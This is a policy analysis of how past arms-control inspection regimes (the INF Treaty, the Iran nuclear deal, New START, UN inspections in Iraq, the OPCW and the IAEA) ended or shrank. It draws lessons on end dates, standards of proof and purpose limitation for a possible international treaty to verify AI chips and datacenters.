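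Both countries worried about what the other's inspectors might learn. Deseret News reported in 2001 that Senator Orrin Hatch of Utah had predicted the Soviet inspectors would be trained intelligence agents, and had feared for the defence companies within the 31 miles the inspectors could travel. At Votkinsk, Soviet officials objected to CargoScan, an American machine that imaged the contents of railcars. According to an official history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, the two sides settled the dispute by changing the equipment and procedures without reducing what the treaty's rules allowed the machine to do.

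The factory monitoring could also end early. After the second year, if neither side assembled a missile like the SS-25 for 12 months in a row, both would lose the right to monitor unless assembly began again. The monitoring lasted until 2001, so this provision evidently never took effect.

### The falling quota

Each side could make 20 short-notice visits a year for the first three years, 15 for the next five and 10 for the last five:

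3×20 + 5×15 + 5×10 = 185 visits.

The Soviet Union had declared 133 facilities. If American inspectors had picked from these at random, a given site would have had a 15 percent chance of a visit in each of the first three years and a 7.5 percent chance in each of the last five. Over the 13 years, the chance of at least one visit would have been about 77 percent. These figures are rough, since inspectors would have favoured suspicious sites and could not visit missile factories.

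The annual inspection quota fell as inspectors had less to check. At first, a cheater could have hidden any of thousands of missiles and launchers, but after 1991 inspectors only had to check that none had come back. Both governments knew every year's quota in advance, so neither had to negotiate a cut or explain one to its own sceptics. When inspections ended, each side gave up ten visits a year rather than twenty. But a government planning to cheat could also see when its risk of a surprise visit would fall. A falling quota would be harder to justify for AI if the number of sites worth inspecting grew over time.

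### How the inspections closed

The INF Treaty already fixed the last day of inspections, but the parties still had to agree on how to finish them. In Geneva on 14 December 2000, the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed an amendment to their working rules. According to the joint statement published by the US government's International Information Programs, the amendment set out principles and procedures for completing the inspections. The amendment did not change the treaty's ban. The Arms Control Association's *Agreement to End INF Inspections Signed* adds that the parties could still use satellites and other ways of collecting data to check compliance.

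Sources give different counts of the inspections under the INF Treaty. The U.S. State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001) counts 851 by the United States and 540 by the Soviet Union and its successors. Disarmament Diplomacy's *INF Treaty Inspection Regime Successfully Concluded* (2001) uses the same figures, for a total of 1,391. But a Russian general gave totals of 770 and 440 in Interfax's *RF, US Military Observers Hold Last Rotation Under INF Treaty* (2001). He spoke on 4 May, four weeks before inspections ended. Inspections in those weeks can't explain gaps of 81 and 100, because by then the treaty allowed each side only ten short-notice visits a year.

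The two governments probably counted different things. An older American tally, also hosted by FAS, lists 452 inspections by Americans and 270 by foreign teams, and counts factory monitoring separately. It dates from after the Soviet collapse, when the missiles were gone and each side had at most 125 short-notice visits left, which puts the final totals by that count at no more than about 577 and 395. The totals from 2001 are all higher, so they must include something else, most likely the rotating monitoring teams at Votkinsk and Magna. Washington and Moscow may have counted those rotations differently, but neither government's figures include a breakdown.

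The Russians left Magna at the end of May 2001. Workers moved the monitoring buildings to Wendover, Utah, for storage, with the Russian fixtures and equipment still inside, according to *Russian Inspection Station*, a local history page. The Americans stayed at Votkinsk because START, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, also allowed them to monitor the plant, according to the Arms Control Association's *Officials Mark End of INF Treaty Inspections*. Russia had the option of continuous monitoring under START too but had not used it. American monitors left Votkinsk when START expired in December 2009, more than 21 years after they had arrived.

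The American inspection agency did not close either. The United States created it in 1988 for the INF Treaty, but it soon took on work under other agreements and grew to 760 people between 1991 and 1994, according to Harahan, in *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. The inspectors also kept their knowledge. The treaty forbade them to disclose what they had learned, even after they left the job, unless their own government permitted it.

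### Why both governments let the inspections lapse

The inspectors could finish their task because each side had declared its missiles and inspectors could watch the last one being destroyed. Steven Steiner, the chief American representative on the treaty's implementation commission, attended the destruction of the final two SS-20s, which the Soviets had painted with the numbers 653 and 654. An AI treaty would have a similar end point if it required states to destroy a fixed stock of chips, but not if it only restricted how they used the chips.

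Equal obligations also made the ending easier. Both sides lost the same rights on 31 May 2001, so neither could present the expiry as a concession by the other. The drawback was that the Soviets and then the Russians spent 13 years checking for production of the banned motors at a Utah plant that no longer made them. But this gave Moscow a presence in Utah to match the American one at Votkinsk.

The United States did not wind down its INF inspections early, even after the Soviet Union had collapsed and its banned missiles were gone. Steiner explains in *Forgotten Parties to the INF* (Budjeryn and Steiner) that Washington insisted on using all its inspection rights in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. START had copied the INF inspection rules word for word, and the Americans did not want those four countries to get used to lax inspections before START took effect. Inspections under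 one treaty can thus stay frequent partly because they set a precedent for another. The United States did let Uzbekistan and Turkmenistan, which had one site each, out of inspections early. It agreed not to inspect them if their sites stayed closed, and in return they gave up their right to inspect American sites.

The last condition was that both sides had another way to detect violations after the inspections ended. Each could keep using its national technical means, which are satellites, sensors and other remote intelligence that work without entry to a site. The treaty forbade both sides to interfere with these or to hide banned activity from them, and this rule had no end date. START inspections also continued. A government gives up much less when inspections end if it still has satellites than if inspections were its only way to detect violations.

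Unusually good relations between Washington and Moscow for most of the 13 years also helped. No other pair of rivals had the same treaty when relations were worse, so there is no way to separate the effect of the treaty's design from the effect of good relations.

### The missile that came later

In July 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the ban with a ground-launched cruise missile that Russia calls the 9M729. Russia denies that the missile can fly 500 kilometres and has made several accusations of its own. One of them, about an American target missile called Hera, dates from before the inspections ended.

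In November 2018, US intelligence chief Daniel Coats said that Russia had probably begun developing the 9M729 missile in secret by the mid-2000s (*Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*). If so, the alleged violation started a few years after the last inspectors had left. Flight tests began in the late 2000s and used a gap in the treaty, which let a country test a missile beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher on land if it meant to deploy the missile on ships or aircraft. Coats said that Russia flew the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then fired the same missile to shorter ranges from a mobile launcher. Either kind of test could look legal by itself, but together they gave Russia a mobile ground-launched missile with a banned range.

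American intelligence noticed the tests in 2008 but took years to understand them. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* quotes Rose Gottemoeller, a senior State Department official, telling Congress in 2015 that the government had not known the missile was ground-launched until later in the test series. The Obama administration mentioned its concerns to members of Congress in late 2011 and raised them with Russia in 2013, five years after the first tests.

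Russia deployed the 9M729 missile in December 2016 but did not acknowledge that it existed until after the United States published its name in late 2017. In December 2018, Russia refused to let Americans inspect the missile, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Says it Won't Let U.S. Inspect Missile* (2018). At talks the next month, Russian diplomats reportedly offered to display it in exchange for a demonstration involving American launchers in Romania. The United States insisted that Russia destroy the missile instead. President Trump had already announced that the United States would leave the treaty, citing the violation and China, which had never joined and was free to build such missiles. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019.

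Russia then kept a declared moratorium on deploying intermediate-range missiles, which it dropped in 2025. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* reports that Russia had been expanding its arsenal beyond the 9M729 while the US military was seeking ground launchers for its own missiles.

### Would the old inspections have caught it?

If the parties had extended the short-notice visits past 2001, inspectors would have had access to some of the sites later linked to the missile. The treaty's list included the Kapustin Yar test range, where press reports say Russia flew the missile, and the Barrikady launcher works in Volgograd. The United States later accused a company there, Titan-Barrikady, of helping to produce the missile system.

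Inspectors would still have struggled to prove anything. With ten visits a year, the Americans might have missed the tests. The host did not learn which site a team would visit until at least four hours after it landed, and could have used that time to drive a mobile launcher away. Missile factories were off limits. The monitors at the gates of the Votkinsk plant were looking for large ballistic missiles, and the plant did not make the missile being tested. American monitors were still there, under START, when the tests began.

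An inspector who did reach the 9M729 would have found a missile that closely resembled a permitted one. In January 2019, Russia displayed the missile's launch canister and said the 9M729 was only slightly longer than the permitted missile, because of a bigger warhead and guidance system. Andrea Thompson, the American official responsible for arms control, argued that examining the missile would not show how far it could fly. A cruise missile's range depends on its fuel, weight and flight path, so inspectors cannot determine it from the missile's dimensions alone.

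Continued inspections would probably not have caught the violation outright. They might have made it more awkward, because Russia would have had to test somewhere else or risk questions about an unfamiliar launcher. They might also have helped analysts connect the two kinds of test sooner. But American officials were confident about the violation for five years and could not persuade Russia to end it, so a failure to detect the violation did not cause the treaty's collapse.

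The case supports ending inspections when another means of detection remains, but that condition is harder to meet for AI. Russia had to fly its missile in the open, where foreign sensors could track it. A developer can train an AI model inside an ordinary-looking datacenter, and satellites may show the building and its power supply but not what the chips are doing.

### The Iran deal's many end dates

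The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers, including the United States and China, had a series of end dates. Iran agreed to limit its production of enriched uranium, which can be used in reactors or, when highly enriched, in bombs. In return, the other parties lifted sanctions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, got more access than its standard rules provided.

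| Due to end | Measure |
|---|---|
| October 2020 | UN embargo on conventional arms sales |
| October 2023 | UN restrictions on ballistic missiles |
| October 2025 | Option for a single party to bring back UN sanctions ("snapback") |
| January 2026 | Cap of 5,060 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium |
| January 2031 | Caps on enrichment level (3.67 percent) and stockpile (300 kg) |
| 2036 | Surveillance of centrifuge parts |
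| 2041 | Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate |

The Iran deal's most important limits were set to end first, with some of the monitoring continuing for another five or ten years. Under the INF Treaty, by contrast, the inspections ended before the ban did. If Iran had expanded enrichment legally in 2031, inspectors could still have looked for a secret supply of centrifuges or uranium. Iran also promised never to build nuclear weapons, and its ordinary inspection duties under the Non-Proliferation Treaty had no expiry date.

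Critics argued that the dates gave Iran a legal route to the bomb. Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu told Congress in 2015 that Iran could obey the deal until the limits expired and then build a large enrichment industry. The deal lengthened Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough enriched uranium for one bomb, from two or three months to about a year. President Obama conceded in April 2015 that after 13 to 15 years this time might shrink almost to zero. Supporters answered that Iran would not have signed permanent limits, and that a later president would have the same options as Obama and know more about Iran's programme.

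The deal broke down before its later expiry dates could be tested. Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, calling the expiry provisions "totally unacceptable", and restored American sanctions. This led Iran to begin exceeding the limits the following year, more than a decade before they were due to end in 2031. In February 2021, Iran stopped giving inspectors the extra access, and in 2022 it removed many of their cameras. By the spring of 2025, it was enriching uranium to 60 percent and could probably have made enough material for a bomb within weeks.

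The deadline for "snapback" sanctions on Iran created a version of the last-period problem, in which the enforcers, rather than the inspected country, were pushed to act while they still could. Snapback allowed Britain, France and Germany to restore UN sanctions without a new Security Council vote, but only until 18 October 2025. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that June, and Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA. The three European governments offered to postpone the deadline if Iran let inspectors return and resumed talks. Iran did not satisfy them, so they started the snapback process in late August, and the sanctions came back in late September, three weeks before the option would have expired.

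The parties to the Iran nuclear deal disagree about whether it ended on time. Iran, Russia and China hold that the Security Council resolution behind it expired on 18 October 2025, while the Europeans and the United States hold that the older UN sanctions are back in force. The cap on centrifuges officially ended in January 2026, but Iran had been ignoring it for years. In March 2026, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, published a commentary on whether the Iran war would set off a new nuclear arms race.

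The Iran nuclear deal lacked most of what had helped the INF inspections end well. Only Iran was inspected, so an expiry date relieved Iran but worried other countries. The inspectors also had no finite task, because Iran kept an enrichment industry that it could expand. Inspectors under an AI treaty that left datacenters running would have no finite task either, but the treaty could avoid one-sided inspections by giving American and Chinese inspectors equal rights.

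### New START lost its inspectors first

New START, which took effect in February 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. It was due to last ten years, with one possible extension of up to five. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year, and the annual limit stayed the same throughout. Both countries met the treaty's limits by the February 2018 deadline. Topychkanov, Kile and Davis, in *US–Russian nuclear arms control and disarmament*, describe this as one of the few positive developments in a year dominated by the INF dispute.

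The United States and Russia paused New START inspections in March 2020 because of Covid-19 and never resumed them. In early 2021 they extended the treaty to 5 February 2026. When the United States tried to restart inspections in August 2022, Russia refused, saying that sanctions and travel restrictions made it harder for its inspectors to work in America. In February 2023, during the war in Ukraine, President Putin suspended Russia's participation, though his government said it would respect the treaty's limits on weapons. The United States then withheld its own data and inspection access.

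NIPP (2026), a hawkish American institute, calls the suspension illegal and notes that the United States kept to the treaty's main limits until it expired. For nearly six of the treaty's fifteen years, neither side had inspectors on the ground. Satellites gave each side a fair idea of how many missiles and bombers the other had, but they could not count the warheads inside a missile, as inspectors had done.

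New START shared two of the INF Treaty's advantages: the obligations were equal, and national technical means remained. But its inspectors were checking forces that both countries were keeping and modernising, so their work had no natural end. The inspections also depended on a political relationship that broke down before the treaty was due to expire. In 2021, the two governments extended the treaty by five years through a simple exchange of notes, but no inspections took place during the extension.

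## How have inspections without a fixed end date ended?

Some agreements tie the end of inspections to a result instead of a date. Inspections in Iraq after 1991 were meant to end once there was proof that the country had no banned weapons, but the UN closed its inspection body in 2007 without that proof. Chemical weapons inspectors left each storage and destruction site once it was empty, but their organisation stayed open. Nuclear inspectors visit a country less often once they are satisfied with it, but keep the right to come back. These cases, like the missile treaties, are only analogies for AI. Iraq is an especially loose analogy because it was a defeated country that did not inspect anyone in return.

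### What the Security Council asked of Iraq

After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 687* (1991) required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with ranges above 150 kilometres, and any material it could use in a nuclear bomb. The IAEA would handle the nuclear part, and a new commission, UNSCOM, would handle the rest. Iraq had 15 days to declare what it held. UN officials then had 45 days to write a disarmament plan, and carrying it out was to take another 45. According to *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a review by UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, many inspectors and Council members expected to finish within about a year.

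Paragraph 22 of the resolution would end the ban on Iraqi exports, mainly oil, once the Council agreed that Iraq had done everything required on weapons. Under paragraph 21, the Council would review the ban on sales to Iraq every sixty days in light of the government's "policies and practices", including its compliance with all relevant resolutions. The long-term monitoring meant to stop Iraq from rearming had neither an end date nor a condition for ending, so inspectors could have stayed in the country even if Iraq had satisfied them completely.

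By 1995 the permanent members of the Security Council disagreed about what Iraq had to do to end sanctions. According to MERIP (1995), a research group on the Middle East, the United States and Britain wanted Iraq to comply with all relevant resolutions before the Council lifted any sanctions, while France read Iraq's obligations more narrowly. UNSCOM's head, Rolf Ekéus, had said that monitoring was in place but that he doubted Iraq's account of its past programmes, so both sides could cite him.

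In *Policy Speech on Iraq*, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright (1997) rejected the view that compliance on weapons would be enough. She thought Saddam Hussein's intentions would never be peaceful and said American determination would last "as long as it takes". The next day, Iraq's Permanent Representative to the United Nations (1997) wrote to the Council that this contradicted paragraph 22. When asked about the conditions for lifting sanctions, a British minister used the wording of paragraph 21 (Hansard, 1998). The Los Angeles Times' *Albright Says Iraq Deal Satisfies Main U.S. Goals* reported that Washington's conditions included an account of 600 missing Kuwaitis.

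Albright also said that the Council had upheld the sanctions in 36 successive reviews. Frequent reviews gave Iraq little protection, because the sanctions stayed in force unless the Council agreed to change them.

Saddam recorded many meetings with his advisers, and American forces captured the recordings in 2003. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter that draws on them, finds that by the end of 1995 his circle no longer believed that cooperation would end the sanctions. Saddam told them that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors", and in August 1998 Iraq stopped cooperating. Ekéus later said that his strategy could work only if Iraq could count on sanctions relief once it had disarmed, which American leaders were politically unable to give. A government under AI monitoring would have the same reason to stop cooperating if it thought that cooperation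 would never bring the monitoring closer to an end.

### Why the proof kept failing

Iraq destroyed most of its banned weapons in 1991, in secret and without inspectors present. It also destroyed many of the records, so it could not later prove what it had done. UNMOVIC (2005) reports that, with the physical evidence gone, inspectors could not establish how much of the nerve agent VX Iraq had made or what had become of it. VX was still on their list of unresolved issues in March 2003.

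In August 1995 Hussein Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law and the head of Iraq's military industry, fled to Jordan and began talking to inspectors. Within two weeks an Iraqi officer hinted that the inspectors should look at a chicken farm Kamil owned, where they found boxes of weapons documents. The CIA concluded in 2004 that Iraq had genuinely been trying to disclose its weapons programs and that major concealment had ended in 1995. At the time, though, the documents made matters worse because they showed how much Iraq had hidden. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) describes how further admissions made the lifting of sanctions unlikely, while continued denial also prevented it.

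A simple model shows both problems. Suppose inspectors start with a suspicion *p* that a country is hiding weapons, and that their searches would find such weapons in any one year with probability *d*. After *n* years in which they find nothing, the remaining suspicion is

p(1 − d)ⁿ ÷ [p(1 − d)ⁿ + (1 − p)].

With *p* at 50 percent and *d* at 60 percent, suspicion falls to 29 percent after one clean year, 6 percent after three and 1 percent after five, but never reaches zero. If a defector then reveals that the searches were much weaker than anyone had thought, and that *d* was really 20 percent, suspicion after the same five clean years rises to 25 percent. Kamil's disclosures had a similar effect on confidence in the inspections before 1995.

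UNMOVIC's review calls proving a negative "a recipe for enduring difficulties and unending inspections". The Arms Control Association's *The Case for Iraq's Qualitative Disarmament* proposed an easier standard, under which inspectors would have to show that Iraq no longer had a meaningful capability to make or use banned weapons, but would not have to account for every component. Strict accounting did sometimes work, however. UNSCOM insisted on tracing about 17 tonnes of missing growth medium, a nutrient for culturing bacteria, and this helped force Iraq to admit in July 1995, before Kamil left, that it had run a biological weapons programme.

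South Africa had also dismantled its nuclear weapons before inspectors arrived, but it then opened its sites and production records to the IAEA, which accepted its account. UNMOVIC's review contrasts Iraq with South Africa and Libya, which both admitted their past programmes and invited inspectors in. An AI developer that deleted a forbidden model in private would be closer to Iraq's position, since it would have complied but have no evidence of it.

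### Inspectors with nothing to inspect

The UN withdrew its inspectors from Iraq in December 1998, and the Security Council created UNMOVIC a year later. The Arms Control Association says UNMOVIC could concentrate on "key remaining disarmament tasks". This made the goal slightly more definite, but the Council still expected UNMOVIC to monitor Iraq for several years after full disarmament. Between November 2002 and March 2003, UNMOVIC made 731 inspections at 411 sites and found no evidence that Iraq had resumed its programmes. Many old questions were still unresolved when the United States and its allies invaded.

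The invaders set up their own search team, the Iraq Survey Group, which found that Iraq had destroyed its most lethal weapons soon after the 1991 war. UNMOVIC no longer had a job to do, but it lasted four more years. The Washington Post's *U.N. Still Looking for Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2007) reported that twenty experts in a Manhattan office were studying satellite images and keeping some 300 inspectors on call for visits that would almost certainly never happen. This cost $10 million a year, paid from Iraqi oil revenue. Dimitri Perricos, who ran the commission, called the situation "unhealthy" but said the decision belonged to the Council.

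The Security Council could not agree on how to end UNMOVIC's work. Russia insisted that UN inspectors confirm Iraq's disarmament, which they could not do without a final visit and the Survey Group's classified reports. The United States wanted UNMOVIC closed but refused to hand over the reports. Security Council Report's *Update Report No. 10* says that some members had wanted to wait for a legitimate Iraqi government, and that the Council argued over whether to preserve the inspectors' expertise. According to Arms Control Wonk's *What to Do with UNMOVIC*, France and Britain wanted to turn the commission into a permanent agency for biological weapons and missiles worldwide. *Preserving UNMOVIC* (Findlay 2004) had examined similar options while the commission was "in limbo".

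On 29 June 2007 the Council voted 14 to 0, with Russia abstaining, to end the mandate immediately, without certification from any UN body. The United Nations' *Security Council Terminates Weapons Inspectors' Mandate in Iraq by Vote of 14-0-1* (2007) records that Perricos left members to decide whether they could accept a "residue of uncertainty". According to Heinlein's report for Voice of America, Russia's ambassador said the age of the issue and some concessions had persuaded Moscow not to block the resolution. By then Iraq had an elected government, which had asked for the commission to close and wanted the unspent money back.

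Limits such as the one on missile range stayed in force after the monitoring ended, but the Arms Control Association's *Security Council Ends UNMOVIC* reported that no comparable system was checking them. The UN had $12 million to liquidate UNMOVIC, whose office closed in February 2008. Although the closure was fairly orderly, UNMOVIC's data will outlast it by decades, with confidential files restricted for 30 years and the most sensitive ones for 60.

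### Chemical weapons: closing one site at a time

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gave inspectors a task they could complete. Eight countries together declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) lived at the destruction plants while the plants were operating and watched the agents being destroyed. The United States had ten years to finish, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*. After several extensions, it destroyed its last munition, which was also the last declared munition in the world, on 7 July 2023.

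Inspectors ended monitoring at each chemical weapons site separately, and could stop checks at a depot before they were sure about the whole country. OPCW (2024) reports that when the United States declared its last two storage depots empty, inspectors visited, confirmed it and stopped systematic checks there. The OPCW's director-general has certified all 97 declared production plants, 74 as destroyed and 23 as converted to permitted uses.

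The organisation also had a routine way to correct mistakes. By the end of 2023 the United States had submitted its 83rd update to its original declaration, and nobody treated the corrections as proof of bad faith. In Iraq, each correction had raised new suspicion. The difference partly reflects what the corrections contained, since Iraq had lied about whole programmes. But an AI regime that punished every late declaration of a chip cluster would give companies a reason not to correct their errors.

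In 2023, the last year in which declared stocks were destroyed, the OPCW spent 44 percent of its inspector-days (2,572 of 5,908) at destruction plants. That work then almost disappeared. Inspections of the ordinary chemical industry, which took another 2,234 days, have no end date, because a factory that makes pesticides or plastics will always have some potential to make weapons. The OPCW also still oversees the destruction of munitions that Japan abandoned in China during the Second World War, and it is still investigating Syria. By the end of 2023, it had resolved four of its 24 questions about Syria's declaration.

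The OPCW had about 200 inspectors in its early years, and Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, put the present number at about 100. A seven-year limit on employment made the reduction easier. If staff joined at an even rate, an agency with this limit can stop hiring and lose half of them in three and a half years without dismissing anyone. Andersson Sundén and colleagues see the limit mainly as a cause of lost expertise, and recommend that an AI inspectorate learn from it.

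The number of inspectors fell, but the budget stayed at roughly €70 million a year through most of the 2010s, as destruction neared its end, and has since risen in cash terms. In May 2023, two months before the last munition was destroyed, the organisation opened a new chemistry and technology centre. As the stocks disappeared, its director-general said that dealing with the use of toxic chemicals as weapons would remain a priority (OPCW, 2023).

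Events support the director-general, though there is a case for calling this mission creep. The OPCW confirmed in September 2017 that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stock. In March 2018 someone tried to kill a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, with Novichok, a Soviet-designed nerve agent. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. The OPCW's confirmation had been accurate, but it could cover only the stock Russia had declared.

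### Nuclear inspections that shrink

The IAEA audits civilian nuclear material in most countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. For each plant and period, its inspectors check a balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Because of measurement errors, the answer is rarely exactly zero, so the agency looks for the loss of a "significant quantity", which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. This is roughly what a state would need for one bomb. Even a loss of this size is hard to detect at the largest plants. If a plant processes 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities.

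An audit also misses whatever a state has not declared, as the IAEA learned when it discovered Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991. It responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, an extra agreement under which states supply more information and allow access to more places. Analysts then combine the state's own reports, inspectors' findings, and other material such as news reports, scientific papers and tips from foreign governments (Krawec 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*). A database of open sources takes in new items twice a day.

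The agency draws its "broader conclusion", that all of a country's nuclear material remained in peaceful use, if it finds no sign that declared material has gone missing or that the country has undeclared material or activities. It does not require perfect accounts. In early 2003 Japan disclosed that, after 25 years of operation, its Tokai reprocessing plant's records listed 206 kilograms more plutonium than had been measured. Officials later explained all but about 59 kilograms, or seven significant quantities. The agency drew the broader conclusion for Japan in 2004. The rest of the evidence about Japan was reassuring, whereas in Iraq similar gaps looked like concealment.

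After the broader conclusion, the agency inspects ordinary power reactors much less often. Before, it visited about every three months so that it would notice any diversion of spent fuel within that time. Afterward, it accepts a delay of up to a year and makes one annual inventory check, plus some random visits at short notice. If one reactor in five received a random visit each year, the average would drop from 4 visits a year to 1.2, a cut of 70 percent. Plants that handle separated plutonium get much smaller reductions, because that material can be made into a weapon quickly.

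Reaching the stage of reduced inspections takes years. Japan's Additional Protocol took effect in December 1999, and its reduced inspections began in September 2004. South Korea's took effect in February 2004, and that summer the government admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a small amount of uranium. Reduced inspections there did not start until 2008.

The agency must reach the conclusion again every year, so no vote is needed to withdraw it. If a state stops applying the protocol, or inspectors find something they cannot explain, the agency does not repeat the conclusion and can return to more frequent visits. The agency needs no new permission for those visits because the underlying agreement never lapsed. The agency's own staff make the judgement and report it to a board of governments, none of which has a veto.

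More than 70 countries have had the broader conclusion in recent years, but the IAEA is still a large operation. It carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. Some of the work has moved from inspectors to analysts. Monitoring continues in a less intrusive form for a country with a good record, and the agency is probably collecting more information about that country than it did in the 1990s.

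A similar scheme for AI could begin with frequent visits to every large datacenter and move to random ones, but it would have to work much faster. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months, so the nearly five years that Japan needed would span two to nine generations of AI. They also point out that the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so inspectors would have to judge whether a capability was dangerous, not just whether a substance was present.

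### How often do such organisations close?

No one has counted how many inspection bodies have ended, but there is a count for international organisations in general. The political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2020) tracked the more than 500 that governments had created since 1815 and found that over a third had ceased to exist by 2015. In later work she found that outside shocks were a leading cause, and that organisations were more likely to end if they were new, had few members or lacked a strong central structure.

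An organisation can continue to exist legally while doing little or nothing. Julia Gray (2018) studied international economic organisations between 1948 and 2013 and classed about 52 percent as alive, 10 percent as dead and 38 percent as "zombies", which still existed but made little or no progress on their mandates. UNMOVIC after 2003 would fit the "zombie" category well.

The best-known figures on whether national agencies survive conflict. Herbert Kaufman (1976) found that of 175 US federal agencies he studied that existed in 1923, 148, or 85 percent, still existed in 1973. David Lewis (2002) found that 62 percent of agencies the US government created between 1946 and 1997 had ended by 1997, often after a change in political control. Much of the gap comes from the method. Lewis followed agencies from their creation, while Kaufman compared two dates, so he missed every agency that appeared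 and vanished in between, and many on his 1923 list had already survived their risky early years.

The four studies are evidence against the idea that official bodies almost never close, but none recorded whether an organisation had finished its job. An AI inspectorate run by the United States and China would be new and have only two members, and Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's findings suggest that this would make it more likely to close early. The national offices supporting it might last longer if they survived their first years.

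### Who decides that the condition is met?

Iraqi officials suspected that inspectors kept finding new questions to keep their UN salaries. Anyone who certifies the end of their own work has that conflict of interest, but the record in Iraq gives little support to the charge. Perricos had asked the Council to revisit his mandate, but governments kept the office open. The OPCW and the IAEA both leave the factual finding to their own staff, and both have reduced inspections as a result.

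For AI, this would work for facthat inspectors can observe, such as whether a datacenter has closed or a set of chips is gone. It would work less well for deciding when to lift the limits on AI, because the conditions researchers have proposed for that depend on whether scientists know how to make advanced AI safe. Inspectors have no special authority on that question, and governments would insist on deciding it. Combining both kinds of condition in one test would repeat the mistake of 1991, when arguments about Saddam's intentions overrode findings about his weapons.

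A workable standard of proof states how large a violation inspectors must be able to find and how likely they must be to find it. An AI treaty might let inspections shrink once inspectors would have had a 90 percent chance of discovering any hidden cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents. The IAEA has used a threshold of 8 kilograms of plutonium for decades, but the threshold for AI chips would have to keep falling. If a chip could do three times as much each year, as the MIRI draft assumes, 37 chips could do after three years what had needed 1,000. Inspectors could therefore get better at finding clusters and still fall short of the standard.

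Whether inspections continue or stop when governments disagree matters even more with five vetoes than with two. Any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto an end to the Iraq inspections. If each had an independent 80 percent chance of accepting an end, all five would accept it only 33 percent of the time. Had the inspections needed renewal instead, any one of the five could have stopped them. That could have ended the inspection mandate sooner after 2003, but it would have been dangerous in 1993, when Iraq was still hiding its biological programme.

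The two vetoes also allow different kinds of bargaining. A government that can block the end of inspections can keep adding conditions with little downside for itself, as Washington did with the missing Kuwaitis. If it can instead block their renewal, it has the kind of leverage Dan Patrick used over the Texas Medical Board, and the states that feel most threatened would have to meet its demands.

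Some measures in the Iran deal did not depend on either veto. The UN restrictions on Iran's missiles were set to end in October 2023, and no government could extend them. Iran could earn an earlier release if the IAEA reached its broader conclusion about the country. The agency was still far from that conclusion when the date came, and Britain and the European Union kept their own sanctions in force.

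## Can monitoring be kept to one purpose?

Purpose limitation is a rule that officials may use a verification regime's information or access only for its stated aim. An end date is no substitute, because it doesn't limit how officials use the regime while it runs. Mission creep is the spread of a power, body or dataset to uses beyond its stated aim. For example, American agencies used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to spy on the Iraqi army, and police in Singapore used data from a Covid-19 app. Neither case involved two rivals inspecting each other, so both are only analogies for an AI treaty.

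### Why purposes widen

Information that is expensive to collect can be copied at almost no cost. Once inspectors have listed every large datacenter with its owner and power supply, a tax office or an air force could use the same list. A reason too weak to justify building the system could still be enough to justify asking for a copy.

Inspectors also can't avoid seeing more than they need. Someone who walks through a datacenter to count chips will notice how the operator connects and cools them, which may be a trade secret. New threats create pressure to use information that officials already hold for other purposes. A minister may promise that officials will use a database only for its original purpose, but after a murder the police will ask why they can't look at a record that might identify the killer.

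### Antennas in the Iraqi camera system

From 1993, UNSCOM, the UN commission overseeing Iraq's disarmament, installed video cameras at weapons plants and research laboratories, and the system eventually covered more than 300 sites. For three years the cameras recorded onto tapes that inspectors drove out from Baghdad to collect. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures by radio through a chain of relay stations. *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N.* (Gellman, 1999) reported that the American technicians who built the relays were intelligence operatives and had hidden antennas inside them. The antennas intercepted microwave links between Iraqi commanders and their troops. Relay stations on the ground were unusually well placed to do this because the links use narrow beams that aircraft and satellites struggle to pick up.

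American agencies already had another channel, radio scanners that they used with the knowledge of UNSCOM's leaders to overhear Iraqi officials arranging to hide weapons from inspectors. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, the United States gave UNSCOM the intercepts that concerned disarmament and kept the rest. Officials argued that Iraq was to blame for the extra intelligence, because the same institutions guarded both the weapons and the regime. Newspapers reported in January 1999 that this extra intelligence had helped the United States choose targets for its December 1998 air strikes.

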